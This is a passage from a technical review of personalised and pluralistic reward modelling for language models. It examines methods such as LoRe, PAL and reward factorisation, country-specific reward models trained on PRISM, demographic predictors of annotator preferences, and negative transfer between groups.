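A limit on the number of dimensions cannot explain any of these results, because there were never fewer dimensions than groups. The shared model also has more parameters than the separate heads. GPT-2 produces 768 features, so two separate heads have 1,536 weights and the shared model has 1,540. GPT-2 large produces 1,280 features, so the separate heads have 2,560 weights and the shared model with 16 dimensions has 20,512.

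The tests of different values of K, the number of dimensions, are consistent with this. On film reviews, 32 dimensions gave the minority its highest average score, but Mukherjee and colleagues used two because that gave the best balance between the groups and the highest win rates. On mathematics, eight and 16 dimensions performed similarly. Mukherjee and colleagues seem to have chosen K using the same measures they report, which gave the shared model an extra chance to do well.

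Another candidate is the underlying network, since the majority's data could have produced better features for everyone if the groups' comparisons had retrained it jointly. This seems unlikely, because the paper describes the network as frozen in both its diagram and its description of the dialogue test. The learning rate for the film-review reward models, 0.005, is also far higher than developers normally use to retrain a whole language model.

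The way training links the two groups is a better explanation. When the majority, group 1, makes a comparison, a small training step changes B. The minority's reward parameters are θ_2 = B w_2, so they change too, in proportion to

e · (w_1 · w_2) · z

where e is again the size of the model's mistake. With separate models, this change would be zero. If the weights are non-negative, as in the theory, then w_1 · w_2 cannot be negative, so each of the majority's comparisons either pulls the minority's reward in the majority's direction or leaves it alone. If the heads start out similar, the minority's model at first learns much the same things as a pooled model. The minority's own comparisons then pull it away, but a short training run may not take it all the way. Where the minority has no relevant data, its model keeps what it learned from the majority.

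This is a form of implicit regularisation, in which the training procedure favours some models over others that fit the data equally well. It resembles starting from a pooled model and then training it further on the minority's comparisons, as *PAFO* does. It would help a small group whose tastes are close to the majority's, but it could harm a group with opposite tastes, especially once that group had enough data to train a decent model alone. On mathematics, where the majority wants brevity and the minority wants elaborate explanations, separate models did better at 15%. This is only weak support because those results are erratic.

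An explicit penalty on large weights would add to the effect. Suppose the penalty is half the sum of the squared entries of B and the heads. For two reward vectors of length 1, the smallest possible penalty in the shared model is 1.41 when the vectors are identical and 2 when they are at right angles. The penalty would therefore push the shared model towards similar rewards for the two groups, whatever the value of K. With separate models, the smallest possible penalty is 1 in both cases. The published settings do not include the strength of any such penalty.

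A simpler possibility is that the minority's separate models trained for too short a time. The film-review dataset has 25,000 training reviews, and the reward models made five passes through their data in batches of 512 comparisons. If each review produced one comparison, a minority with 1% of the data had 250, which is less than one batch. Its separate model would then have received five updates, while the shared model would have received about 245. On mathematics, the same calculation gives six updates against about 350. Some of the shared model's advantage may therefore come from longer training, which the separate models could also have had.

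A fair test would include a separate two-layer model for each group, with nothing shared, trained for as many updates as the shared one. Training a pooled model further on the minority's comparisons would show how much a good starting point helps by itself. The published experiments include neither model. They also score only the final language model's answers, although the theory is about how accurately the reward model captures the minority's preferences. Both versions of the paper link to a code repository, where readers might be able to check how many updates each model received, whether the network stayed frozen and whether training used the pessimism term. Researchers would need more groups than dimensions to test whether a small set of shared dimensions helps.

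## Adding a new group or person from few comparisons

Research on personalisation usually has more groups than dimensions, because it treats each person as a group. To add someone new, developers keep the dimensions fixed and estimate only that person's weights.

In 2025, three teams proposed nearly the same model for adding a new group or person from few comparisons. Bose and colleagues called theirs LoRe, Barreto and colleagues called theirs a reward-feature model, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues introduced the third in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. PAL, the prototype method of Chen and colleagues, handles newcomers in much the same way.

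| Method | What everyone shares | What each person has | Who made the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe (Bose and colleagues) | K reward functions | K non-negative weights that sum to one | Simulated people and real annotators |
| PAL (Chen and colleagues) | K prototypes and a space for comparing answers with them | K non-negative weights that sum to one | Mostly simulated preferences for newcomers |
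| Reward features (Barreto and colleagues) | K reward functions | K weights of either sign | Simulated people, and reward models standing in for groups |
| Reward factorisation (Shenfeld and colleagues) | K reward functions | K weights of either sign | Simulated people and 28 volunteers |

### How LoRe works

LoRe starts from an existing reward model, which stays frozen and turns each prompt and answer into 4,096 features. One new linear layer, the matrix B, turns these into K scores. In the first step, training finds the B and the weights that minimise

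Σ_u (1/N_u) Σ −log σ(w_u · Bᵀz)

The outer sum runs over people and the inner one over each person's comparisons. Dividing by N_u makes everyone count equally, however many comparisons they made. If the outer sum ran over groups instead, a group with 100 comparisons would influence the dimensions as much as a group with 10,000. This stops the largest group from dominating the choice of dimensions, but also gives more influence to the noise in a small group's choices.

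In the second step, developers freeze B and minimise the same loss over only the newcomer's K weights. With ten dimensions and 643 people in training, LoRe learns 47,390 parameters, compared with about 2.4 million for PAL in the same setting. Because a newcomer's reward is a weighted sum of known functions, developers can also use existing methods to steer a language model towards that reward without training a new model.

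### How accurate LoRe is for newcomers

Bose and colleagues used three datasets. One of them, PersonalLLM, contains 10,402 prompts with eight answers each, all scored by ten existing reward models. A simulated person is a set of weights on those ten scores. They created 1,000 people for training, with 45 comparisons each, and 1,000 newcomers, with nine each. In the most diverse setting, LoRe correctly predicted 93.3% of newcomers' choices on new prompts, compared with 86.4% for a pooled model.

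This test favours LoRe, because the simulated people's rewards have exactly the form LoRe assumes. Their weights were also easier to find than they might appear, because under the usual definition of the distribution that generated them, people in this setting put on average at least 99% of their weight on one of the ten reward models. The nine comparisons were therefore mostly needed to identify which of ten types a person was. Even in the setting labelled "near uniform" in the paper, the average largest weight is at least 55%.

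The other two datasets record real people's choices. The first contains comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Bose and colleagues trained on 20 of 40 annotators and treated the rest as newcomers with 50 comparisons each. The second is PRISM, where they split 1,286 people evenly between training and newcomers, and the newcomers averaged fewer than four comparisons each.

On PRISM, LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of choices for both newcomers and the people in training, while the pooled model predicted 61.0% and 64.0%, respectively. LoRe's accuracy for newcomers is surprisingly high, because four choices between two answers have only 16 possible outcomes and so provide little information about a person's weights.

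In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) tested LoRe again on the same three datasets. The table gives the percentage of newcomers' choices that each model predicted.

| Dataset | Pooled, original test | LoRe, original test | Pooled, retest | LoRe, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | 86.4 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
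| Reddit, 100 comparisons per person in training | 60.0 | 66.2 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Reddit, 150 comparisons per person in training | 64.3 | 66.7 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| PRISM | 61.0 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 59.7 |

In the retest, LoRe lost its advantage on PersonalLLM and PRISM and kept a small one on Reddit. Lee and colleagues used a smaller network and retrained all of it, so their results are not directly comparable with the original ones. But a weaker network would presumably have hurt the pooled model too, and on PRISM that model's accuracy hardly changed while LoRe's fell by 11 points. LoRe may have done worse because the whole network was retrained with so few comparisons per person.

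Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method, as was *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), which found LoRe, PAL and reward factorisation less accurate than its own method on every dataset. Still, the 71% figure needs independent replication. The evidence that real newcomers benefit is better on Reddit, where each had 50 comparisons. Even there, the advantage fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when the people in training supplied more data, because the pooled model improved faster.

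Chen and colleagues suggest giving a newcomer with no comparisons the average weights of the people in training. Testing LoRe on PRISM with those weights would be a simple control. If it did almost as well, its advantage would have little to do with the newcomers' own choices. However, Bose and colleagues report that accuracy rose as newcomers supplied more comparisons, which suggests that the choices mattered.

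### Prototypes for newcomers

PAL's main test with newcomers uses the version of the Reddit data in which people differ only in whether they prefer long or short summaries, and most prefer long ones. With two prototypes and ten comparisons per newcomer, PAL correctly predicted 91.6% of newcomers' choices, compared with 92.8% for people in the training data.

The abstract describes PAL as 36% more accurate for newcomers than the best earlier method, which scored about 55%. That method treats all newcomers alike, so it could not use their ten comparisons. The task is also easy to personalise, since there is only one thing to learn about each person. The result shows that PAL can place a newcomer in one of two known groups, but real newcomers may not fit either.

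Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on real people's choices between generated images, though not on newcomers. A version with a single prototype, which cannot distinguish between people, already beat earlier models. They suggest that strict instructions to annotators had removed most of the disagreement. When they added red and blue filters to the images and simulated two groups with opposite colour preferences, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a pooled model.

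Because PAL's weights cannot be negative, it cannot represent a newcomer whose tastes lie outside the range of its prototypes. Chen and colleagues propose adding prototypes as new people arrive, but learning a prototype takes much more data than learning a set of weights.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Most tests give newcomers random comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues instead choose each question according to what the earlier answers left uncertain. Let s = Bᵀz be the difference between two answers on each of the K dimensions, and let p be the current estimate of the probability that the newcomer prefers the first answer. After several questions, the information about the newcomer's weights is summarised by

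H = Σ p(1 − p) s sᵀ + cI

where c is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The next question is the pair with the largest value of sᵀH⁻¹s. Suppose a newcomer has so far compared only answers of different lengths. H is then large in the direction of length and small in the direction of, say, formality, so the method looks for two answers that differ in formality. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

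The saving could be larger for groups, since developers often have to recruit a small group's members specially. But the method can only measure preferences along dimensions it already has. If a new group cares about citations and no column of B represents them, nothing in H will show that a dimension is missing.

Shenfeld and colleagues also need several people to judge the same pairs during training. They use the overlap to find a good starting point for B, because training from a random start gave unstable results. PRISM has no such overlap, so they added choices by language models playing different people, which makes their PRISM results partly simulated.

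Their most direct evidence comes from 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons, which determined their weights on the reward functions. They then made 15 more comparisons, each between a standard GPT-4o answer and a personalised version of it. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time, even though the reward functions came entirely from simulated people. However, the personalised answers may have been better for everyone. Showing some volunteers answers personalised for somebody else would have tested this.

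The benefit probably varied considerably between volunteers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 57.4% to 76.6%, about twice as wide as expected from 420 independent comparisons. If the researchers calculated the interval from each volunteer's own win rate, a rough estimate is that a fifth of the volunteers would have preferred the standard answers over many comparisons.

### More people or more comparisons from each

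Someone collecting training data with a fixed budget can recruit many people for a few comparisons each or fewer people for more. Barreto and colleagues analyse this choice by bounding the gap between a reward model's average loss on the training data and its average loss over the whole population. With m people, n comparisons from each and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap for a given model is no more than

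(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm · (V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within measures how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies between people. More comparisons per person reduce only the effect of V_within. Suppose, for example, that the loss lies between 0 and 1, V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05.

| People | Comparisons from each | Bound on the gap |
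|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

Once 100 people have made 100 comparisons each, asking them for more barely helps, but spreading the same 10,000 comparisons over 1,000 people cuts the bound by nearly three quarters. PAL's theory gives a similar result. Its bound on the newcomer error caused by imperfect prototypes shrinks only when more people join.

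By this formula, one comparison from each person is best, but that would be a mistake for learning a shared representation. With only one choice per person, knowing who made each choice is useless, and opposite tastes can cancel out. When Barreto and colleagues extend the bound to newcomers, they assume that each person also supplies some comparisons for fitting their weights. If fitting takes 30 comparisons on top of the first, a budget of 10,000 covers about 320 people.

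In the main simulation of a reward-feature model, 30 comparisons per person were enough to predict the choices of 500 newcomers well. With ten comparisons, the model was right about 70% of the time, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten in their prompts, did no better than chance. Newer models may do better, but they still find personal preferences difficult to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) used different tasks, and the best frontier model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain.

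### Allowing for uncertainty about the weights

A newcomer with four comparisons and one with 400 can end up with the same estimated weights, although the first estimate deserves much less trust. Lee and colleagues propose variational reward factorisation, which represents each person as a probability distribution instead of a single point. Everyone shares K reward functions, a reference distribution for each function, and a network that takes comparisons as input. Each person's own distribution is the only individual part, and it determines their weights.

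The network converts each of the newcomer's comparisons into a normal distribution with mean μ_i and variance σ_i². The method then combines them:

μ_u = Σ(μ_i / σ_i²) / Σ(1 / σ_i²) and σ_u² = 1 / Σ(1 / σ_i²)

Clearer comparisons count for more, and the variance shrinks as comparisons accumulate. A reward function gets a high weight if its reference distribution is close to the person's. This needs no fitting, so it takes 0.6 milliseconds per newcomer, compared with roughly 100 milliseconds for LoRe and similar methods. The speedup matters for a service with millions of users but not for a developer adding a dozen groups.

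The method also makes predictions less confident when the reward functions disagree about a pair. Suppose a person has equal weights on two functions, which favour the first answer by 3 and by −1. The average is 1, so the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability is 73%. The disagreement between the functions has a variance of 4, and the method's formula,

σ(average / √(1 + π · variance / 8))

lowers the probability to 65%.

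The uncertainty in the 65% comes from a mixture of tastes, not a lack of data. Someone who values both things equally gets the same adjustment even after thousands of comparisons. σ_u² also doesn't grow when a person's comparisons point in different directions, because its formula does not contain the means. Using σ_u² to decide whether a group needs more data would therefore be risky, particularly if the group's members disagree with each other.

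In Lee and colleagues' tests, the method predicted 95.1% of simulated newcomers' choices in the most diverse PersonalLLM setting, compared with 90.5% for the pooled model. The gains were smaller for real newcomers, at 61.6% compared with 60.2% on PRISM and 62.4% compared with 60.4% on the larger Reddit set. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7 on PRISM but grew slightly on the larger Reddit set.

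### Inferring the reward without refitting

Sun and colleagues use a transformer with the same parameters for everyone, so only the set of example choices differs from person to person. The method has poor accuracy for people unlike those in training, and they propose recording how long each choice took to improve it.

They use a standard psychological model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Code a choice of the first answer as +1 and of the second as −1. In suitable units of time, the model implies

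reward difference = ½ × (average choice / average response time)

A reward difference of 1 gives an average choice of 0.46 and an average time of 0.23, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91 and 0.15. Dividing the average choice by the average time recovers the strength of the preference, which cannot be recovered from a single binary choice. The averages have to come from several people who judge the same pair and share the same reward, so the theory applies to adding a group of like-minded people rather than a single person.

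Adding response times raised accuracy for simulated people unlike those in training from 78.3% to 89.1% in a simple transformer and from 69.4% to 87.5% in GPT-2. In a test with 42 real people choosing between pairs of foods, with 16 example choices, accuracy for a new set of participants rose from 63.1% to 70.5%.

The food experiment differs from rating a language model's answers. The model's inputs included each participant's own ratings of the foods, so it only had to infer how the participant combined those ratings. Response times would also be harder to interpret for written answers, because a long answer takes longer to read whether or not the reader has a strong preference.

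*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a compromise in which a newcomer's choices temporarily change some of the network's parameters. All three of its benchmarks use simulated people.

### From new people to new groups

No test of LoRe or variational reward factorisation on real people has added a new group. The researchers split people at random, so if a country supplied 5% of the participants, it probably supplied about 5% of those in training. The people added later were new individuals from groups already represented in training. Adding a group that was absent from training is harder, because its reward may not fit the existing dimensions. Leaving a whole country out of training and then adding it would test this.

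Barreto and colleagues come closer to testing a new group with an experiment that uses existing reward models in place of people. Each model had learned from many people's choices, so it represents something like a group's average. The researchers held out one model at a time, learned features from the rest and used 50 comparisons to fit the held-out model's weights on those features. The reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. The researchers had removed pairs on which two or fewer of the models disagreed with the majority, so this result covers only cases with substantial disagreement and doesn't indicate how common they are.

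Unlike an individual's weights, a group's weights represent people who may differ from one another. When they do, the group's model tends to follow the group's majority, just as a pooled model follows the majority of the whole population.

The number of members who supply the comparisons affects how accurately a developer can estimate the group's average preferences. Suppose members' weights on brevity have a standard deviation of 0.5, and a developer collects 100 comparisons in total between answers that differ by one unit of brevity. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each comparison adds noise with a variance of at least 4, so the squared error in the group's average weight is roughly 0.25/m + 4/100, where m is the number of members asked. The squared error is about 0.29 for one member, 0.09 for five and 0.04 for 100. Fifteen comparisons from one volunteer may describe that volunteer well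 but represent the group poorly. Even a perfect estimate of the group's average would be wrong by about 0.5 for a typical member.

LoRe's average accuracy of 71% on PRISM could also hide poor accuracy for one group. The average would be the same if the model correctly predicted 72.4% of choices for 95% of newcomers and 45%, worse than guessing, for the other 5%. The margins of about one point that Bose and colleagues report do not rule this out, because they describe variation between random splits of the data, not between people.

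PRISM has too few comparisons per person to show which individuals a model serves badly. With four test comparisons, one person's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 23 percentage points. Combining 100 people from the same group reduces the standard error to a little over two points, so reporting accuracy by group would reveal problems that individual results cannot.

Training can also emphasize people whose choices the model predicts badly. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this while learning a common starting point for everyone's weights, from which a few small training steps should produce a good fit for any new person. The method is meant to help people with unusual preferences, whom training for average accuracy may neglect. But a high loss can also come from someone who clicks carelessly, and the method gives that person more influence too. Repeated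 comparisons would again help to distinguish unusual preferences from careless clicking.

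## How much real groups of annotators share

A shared representation can help real groups only if they have something in common, whether their choices, the weights behind those choices or just the considerations they weigh. Researchers have looked for common values in ratings of chatbot answers, responses to moral dilemmas and judgements of short texts. Each kind of data can reveal only some forms of sharing.

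Many studies of chatbot answers use PRISM, a dataset introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Its 1,500 English-speaking participants came from many countries and include samples that match the census populations of the UK and the US. Participants described themselves in a survey, started conversations with language models and scored the answers. The dataset's creators sought topics on which values and cultures differ and gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good. An anonymised ID links each score to a participant's profile, so researchers can sort the data by country or age.

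### Adapting a general reward model to seven countries

Oh and colleagues used PRISM to build reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They started with a general reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, and trained it further on each country's comparisons. They also used the general model's scores, written g(x, y) here, to decide which comparisons to use and how much to weight each one.

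Their filter keeps a comparison if the general model gives the annotator's choice a probability below a threshold τ:

σ(g(x, y⁺) − g(x, y⁻)) < τ

With τ at 0.5, the filter removes every comparison that the general model already predicts. Each remaining comparison then gets the weight

W = min(1, e^((g(x, y⁺) − g(x, y⁻)) / β))

which multiplies its term in the usual loss. (This β is unrelated to the penalty strength in RLHF.) With β at 1, the weight is the odds that the general model gave to the annotator's choice, up to a maximum of 1. A choice with a 40% probability gets a weight of 0.67, and one with a 1% probability gets 0.01.

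Oh and colleagues reason that a mild disagreement with the general model probably reflects a subtle cultural difference, while a sharp one is more likely to be an error. This may often be true, but it assumes that cultural differences are small. If people in a country strongly preferred answers that the general model scores very low, the method would give almost no weight to the comparisons that show this preference.

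With τ at 0.5, the share of data that survives the filter (about half with the OpenAssistant model and a third with a newer one, Tülu 3) is the general model's error rate, not the share of each country's preferences that is distinctive. In the detailed results, 40.8% of the training comparisons survived the OpenAssistant filter, and that model was wrong about 41.5% of the test comparisons. A general model that guessed at random would leave half of the data, however much the country had in common with everyone else.

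The table gives the average accuracy across the seven countries. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the general model's accuracy in each country.

| Training | All comparisons | Where the general model is wrong | Where the general model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the general model itself) | 58.55 | 0 | 100 |
| All the country's data | 62.12 | 27.37 | 87 |
| Filtered data only | 46.87 | 63.01 | 36 |
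| Filtered and weighted | 62.72 | 40.57 | 78 |
| Filtered and weighted, tuned | 63.42 | 28.69 | 88 |

The model trained only on filtered data did not learn when to contradict the general model. It reversed 63% of the general model's wrong rankings but also 64% of the right ones, so the first figure alone overstates how well it captures what is distinctive about a country. The model trained on all the country's data did better in this respect. It reversed 27% of the wrong rankings and only 13% of the right ones, so it must have learned something about where the general model fails.

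The tuned version raises τ to 0.7, which keeps 58% of the data. About three in ten of the comparisons it keeps were predicted correctly but without much confidence by the general model. It beats training on all the data by 1.3 points. The published percentages imply that the test sets range from 122 comparisons for Mexico to 462 for Chile, so each average has a sampling error of at least a point. Testing both models on the same comparisons cancels some of that error. Oh and colleagues also seem to have used scores on these test comparisons to choose the tuned settings.

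### Why a general model gets a country wrong

A general model can fail to predict a choice because the country has different values, because the annotator was inconsistent, or because the model is bad at judging answers. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may have made errors, and they say their "true country-specific" comparisons should not be taken to capture authentic cultural values. Their published examples suggest that all three causes contribute.

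One Canadian asked whether they were too old to start learning Japanese. One response thanked them for asking and discussed how hard the language is. The other seemed to continue the question in the asker's voice, giving an age of 58. The Canadian preferred the proper answer, but the general model scored the other more than six points higher. This preference isn't particularly Canadian, and the general model was wrong.

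In another example, a Chilean participant scored two answers about cheating in exams at 94 and 93. The one-point difference counted as a preference for the first answer, and as a disagreement because the general model preferred the second. The participant might well have reversed the scores on another day. A New Zealander's scores are more likely to reflect a difference in values. On whether schools should teach gender studies, this participant gave 100 to an answer that took no position and 56 to one that supported the idea, while the general model slightly favoured the supportive answer. Even this may show what one person thinks rather than what New Zealanders think.

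Annotator noise alone could explain much of the disagreement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even if every country had the same values, a perfect general model would still mispredict 27% of choices between answers that differ in reward by 1.

Errors in the general model probably explain much of the rest. When Oh and colleagues started from Tülu 3, training on all of a country's data raised average accuracy only from 62.55% to 62.86%, compared with a gain of 3.6 points when they started from the OpenAssistant model. The newer model may not make the mistakes that had looked like national differences, or such a large model may need more data to learn a country's preferences. Elle's tests somewhat support the first explanation. How closely a reward model matched the opinions of PRISM participants depended more on the model than on the demographic group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match with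 all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models.

Oh and colleagues left out the US and the UK because they regard them as representing majority opinion, so there is no error rate for the general model in those two countries to compare with its error rate in the other seven. In other researchers' tests of LoRe, pooled models correctly predicted 60% to 61% of newcomers' choices across PRISM as a whole. Those models had different training and test data, but the figures suggest that annotators' choices in these seven countries are not unusually hard to predict.

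Oh and colleagues controlled for the amount of data. Training on comparisons the filter selected gave 63.7% accuracy, while training on a random selection of the same size gave 60.3%. The selection therefore matters, but it would also help if the filter mainly found the general model's ordinary mistakes rather than preferences specific to a country. Testing Chile's reward model on Mexico's comparisons would distinguish the two explanations. If it did as well there as Mexico's own model, the two models would have learned corrections that apply to both countries.

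Such a test would also need more people. Oh and colleagues included countries with more than 20 participants and held out 15% of the participants for testing, so a country with 30 participants would have only four or five in its test set. With so few, national differences are hard to tell apart from personal ones. Nearly all the conversations are also in English, which probably makes the Chilean and Mexican participants unrepresentative of their countries.

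As a separate check, Oh and colleagues had their reward models score the possible answers to opinion survey questions, then compared the scores with how people in each country had answered. The similarity rose from about 83% to 92% for Chile, Mexico and Canada, and fell slightly for Australia. These were countries where the method had already done well on PRISM. Noise in PRISM can't easily explain the improvement, but part of it could come from the scores being less extreme, which would bring them closer to the spread of opinion in almost any country.

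### Common directions in moral dilemmas

PRISM comparisons can show whether groups make the choices a general model would predict, but they do not directly show the weights behind those choices. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) was designed to measure weights. It asked visitors to a website what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone, and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

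The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, their sex and whether they were crossing the road legally. For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often people spared characters with one attribute than those with the opposite one, averaging over the other factors. People spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, which means they spared the young about three times in four. The other strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer.

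Nearly half a million participants also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed the direction of any preference, and their effects were all small. Men and women both tended to spare women, for example, but women did so more often.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 of them into three clusters by their preferences. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a cluster of mostly Latin American countries. All three clusters gave similar weight to whether pedestrians were obeying the law. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) likewise found that 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save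 several showed the same qualitative pattern in every country, but that its strength varied.

These results suggest that countries share the direction of most moral preferences but differ in how much weight they give each one. If the same were true of preferences about chatbot answers, requiring group weights to be non-negative, as several methods do, would cause few problems. The experiment could not test whether people consider the same factors, because the researchers chose all nine and participants could not add others.

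Individuals can have opposite preferences even when the average favors one side. If people spare women 10 percentage points more often than men, everyone might lean slightly that way, or 55% of people might always spare women while 45% always spare men. The sample was also self-selected, so the results may not represent each country's population.

### Differences within countries

Chance probably explains some of the variation in values that Zhang and colleagues found within each of the five countries they surveyed. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, and only about seven of those 20 would have concerned each of the two value dimensions. If people chose at random among the two opposing answers and a balanced one, their scores on a scale from 0 to 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, and some people would fall on each side of both dimensions.

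In Zhang and colleagues' other dataset, Community Alignment, the median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. Its 3,603 annotators are from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas only one person judged each prompt in PRISM. Researchers can therefore check directly whether two people from the same country agree more often than two people from different countries.

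Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used Community Alignment to look for what annotators disagree about. They trained a small network to find recurring differences between paired answers, had a language model describe each one, and estimated how much each affected people's choices. Annotators differed by far the most on format. Most preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Two annotators picked at random would therefore disagree on format about 30% of the time.

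This is unusually direct evidence that real people can judge answers by the same feature but give it weights of opposite sign. The feature is a matter of style, and moral preferences may not vary in the same way. Giving each annotator a personal weight on this feature, using 16 of that person's conversations, improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by at most 1.1%. The gain is small, but the other features still had the same weight for everyone.

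The method also gives some idea of how many dimensions a reward model needs. Movva and colleagues used 32 features for each of seven datasets, with an average of only four active in each pair of answers. These features achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, so a short list can apparently account for much of why people prefer one answer to another. The remaining third might include what matters most to a small group. Movva and colleagues also learned a separate list for each dataset, so the result does not show that one list would work for all of them.

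### What demographic labels predict

Sharing data between groups requires labels that track preferences, and researchers often use age, gender or race because these are easy to record. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how much such labels help predict people's judgements of texts. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 annotators rated how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating, using the same kind of network that is used for reward models.

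One version of the model received only the text. The others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), ID number, or both. On new texts rated by annotators from the training data, demographics improved predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to ID numbers made hardly any further difference.

The demographic labels barely helped in the more important test, which used annotators who were absent from training. Orlikowski and colleagues show that the earlier improvement came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of characteristics. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her demographic description works as an ID number. The labels brought no consistent gain for annotators whose combination was common.

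The result may not hold for every dataset. As Orlikowski and colleagues point out, Fleisig and colleagues found in 2023 that demographic labels predicted individual ratings better than ID numbers did. All of the annotators in *Beyond Demographics* were American, so the study could not measure how well nationality predicts preferences. Rating one text is also a different task from choosing between two chatbot answers.

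Other evidence suggests that some labels do carry information about groups. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and the UK each talk to two chatbots at once and pick the better one. The researchers ranked 28 language models and measured how far each model's rank within a demographic group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among British people aged 55 and over.

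Rankings can exaggerate differences in taste. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so a slight change in preferences could move them several places. But this should affect all three kinds of group, so the larger figure for age probably reflects a real difference in how age groups judge whole language models. The groups could be weighing the same considerations differently or using different considerations altogether.

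The two studies are compatible because groups can differ on average even when knowing someone's group reveals little about that person. Suppose the average weight on brevity is 0.1 in one group and −0.1 in another of the same size, and individuals within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5. Group membership then explains only about 4% of the variation between people. A large study would detect the difference between the averages, but knowing someone's group would hardly help to predict their choices. A developer could do better by grouping annotators by their choices.

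### Agreement depends on the prompts

How often groups agree also depends on what researchers ask them about. Suppose two groups agree on 90% of comparisons about facts and 50% of comparisons about values. They will agree 82% of the time in a dataset where four fifths of the comparisons concern facts and the rest concern values, and 58% of the time in one where four fifths concern values and the rest concern facts.

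PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, which complicates comparisons between countries. If people in one country mostly asked about politics and those in another about travel, their reward models would differ even if everyone had the same values. These comparisons are more convincing when everyone judges the same answers, as in Zhang and colleagues' survey.

The answers that annotators compare also affect which preferences a dataset measures. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to have conversations about values, but Movva and colleagues found that the two datasets measure different preferences. PRISM's answers, which came from many language models, often differ in tone or in whether they engage with a sensitive question at all. Community Alignment's answers, which one language model wrote with instructions to express diverse values, differ more in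 content. A group could therefore appear to share most of its preferences with others in one dataset and few in the other.

Movva and colleagues also found that emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by annotators in Community Alignment by 34 percentage points. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, which suggests that they did not reject these answers out of indifference to the environment. In the examples that Movva and colleagues examined, the answers had brought up sustainability when it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model that learned a negative weight for sustainability from these comparisons could misjudge the same people's preferences when a question is about the environment.

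Differences in moral values may hardly show up in everyday conversations. Petrova and colleagues let participants choose their own topics and asked them to compare chatbots on several qualities. Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but declared an overall tie only 10% of the time. The ties on trust, ethics and safety could mean that people have similar moral standards, but it is at least as likely that most conversations gave the chatbots no chance to violate them.

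## When sharing makes the minority's model worse

Training on other groups' comparisons can make a group's reward model less accurate than training on its own comparisons alone. Researchers call this negative transfer. Low accuracy by itself doesn't establish negative transfer, since it may only reflect a lack of data.

### The right baseline

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave the idea a formal definition. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) states it as a difference between two errors, which for group u would be

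gap_u = error_u(trained on all groups) − error_u(trained on group u alone)

Both errors are for new comparisons from group u, and both models come from the same algorithm. A positive gap means negative transfer.

The shared model's accuracy for a group should therefore be compared with that of a separate model trained only for that group, not with its accuracy for other groups. Suppose a shared model predicts 90% of the majority's choices and 70% of the minority's. Sharing helped the minority by ten percentage points if a separate model would have predicted 60% of its choices, but hurt it if the separate model would have predicted 75%. This comparison makes sharing look better than it is when the separate model is badly trained.

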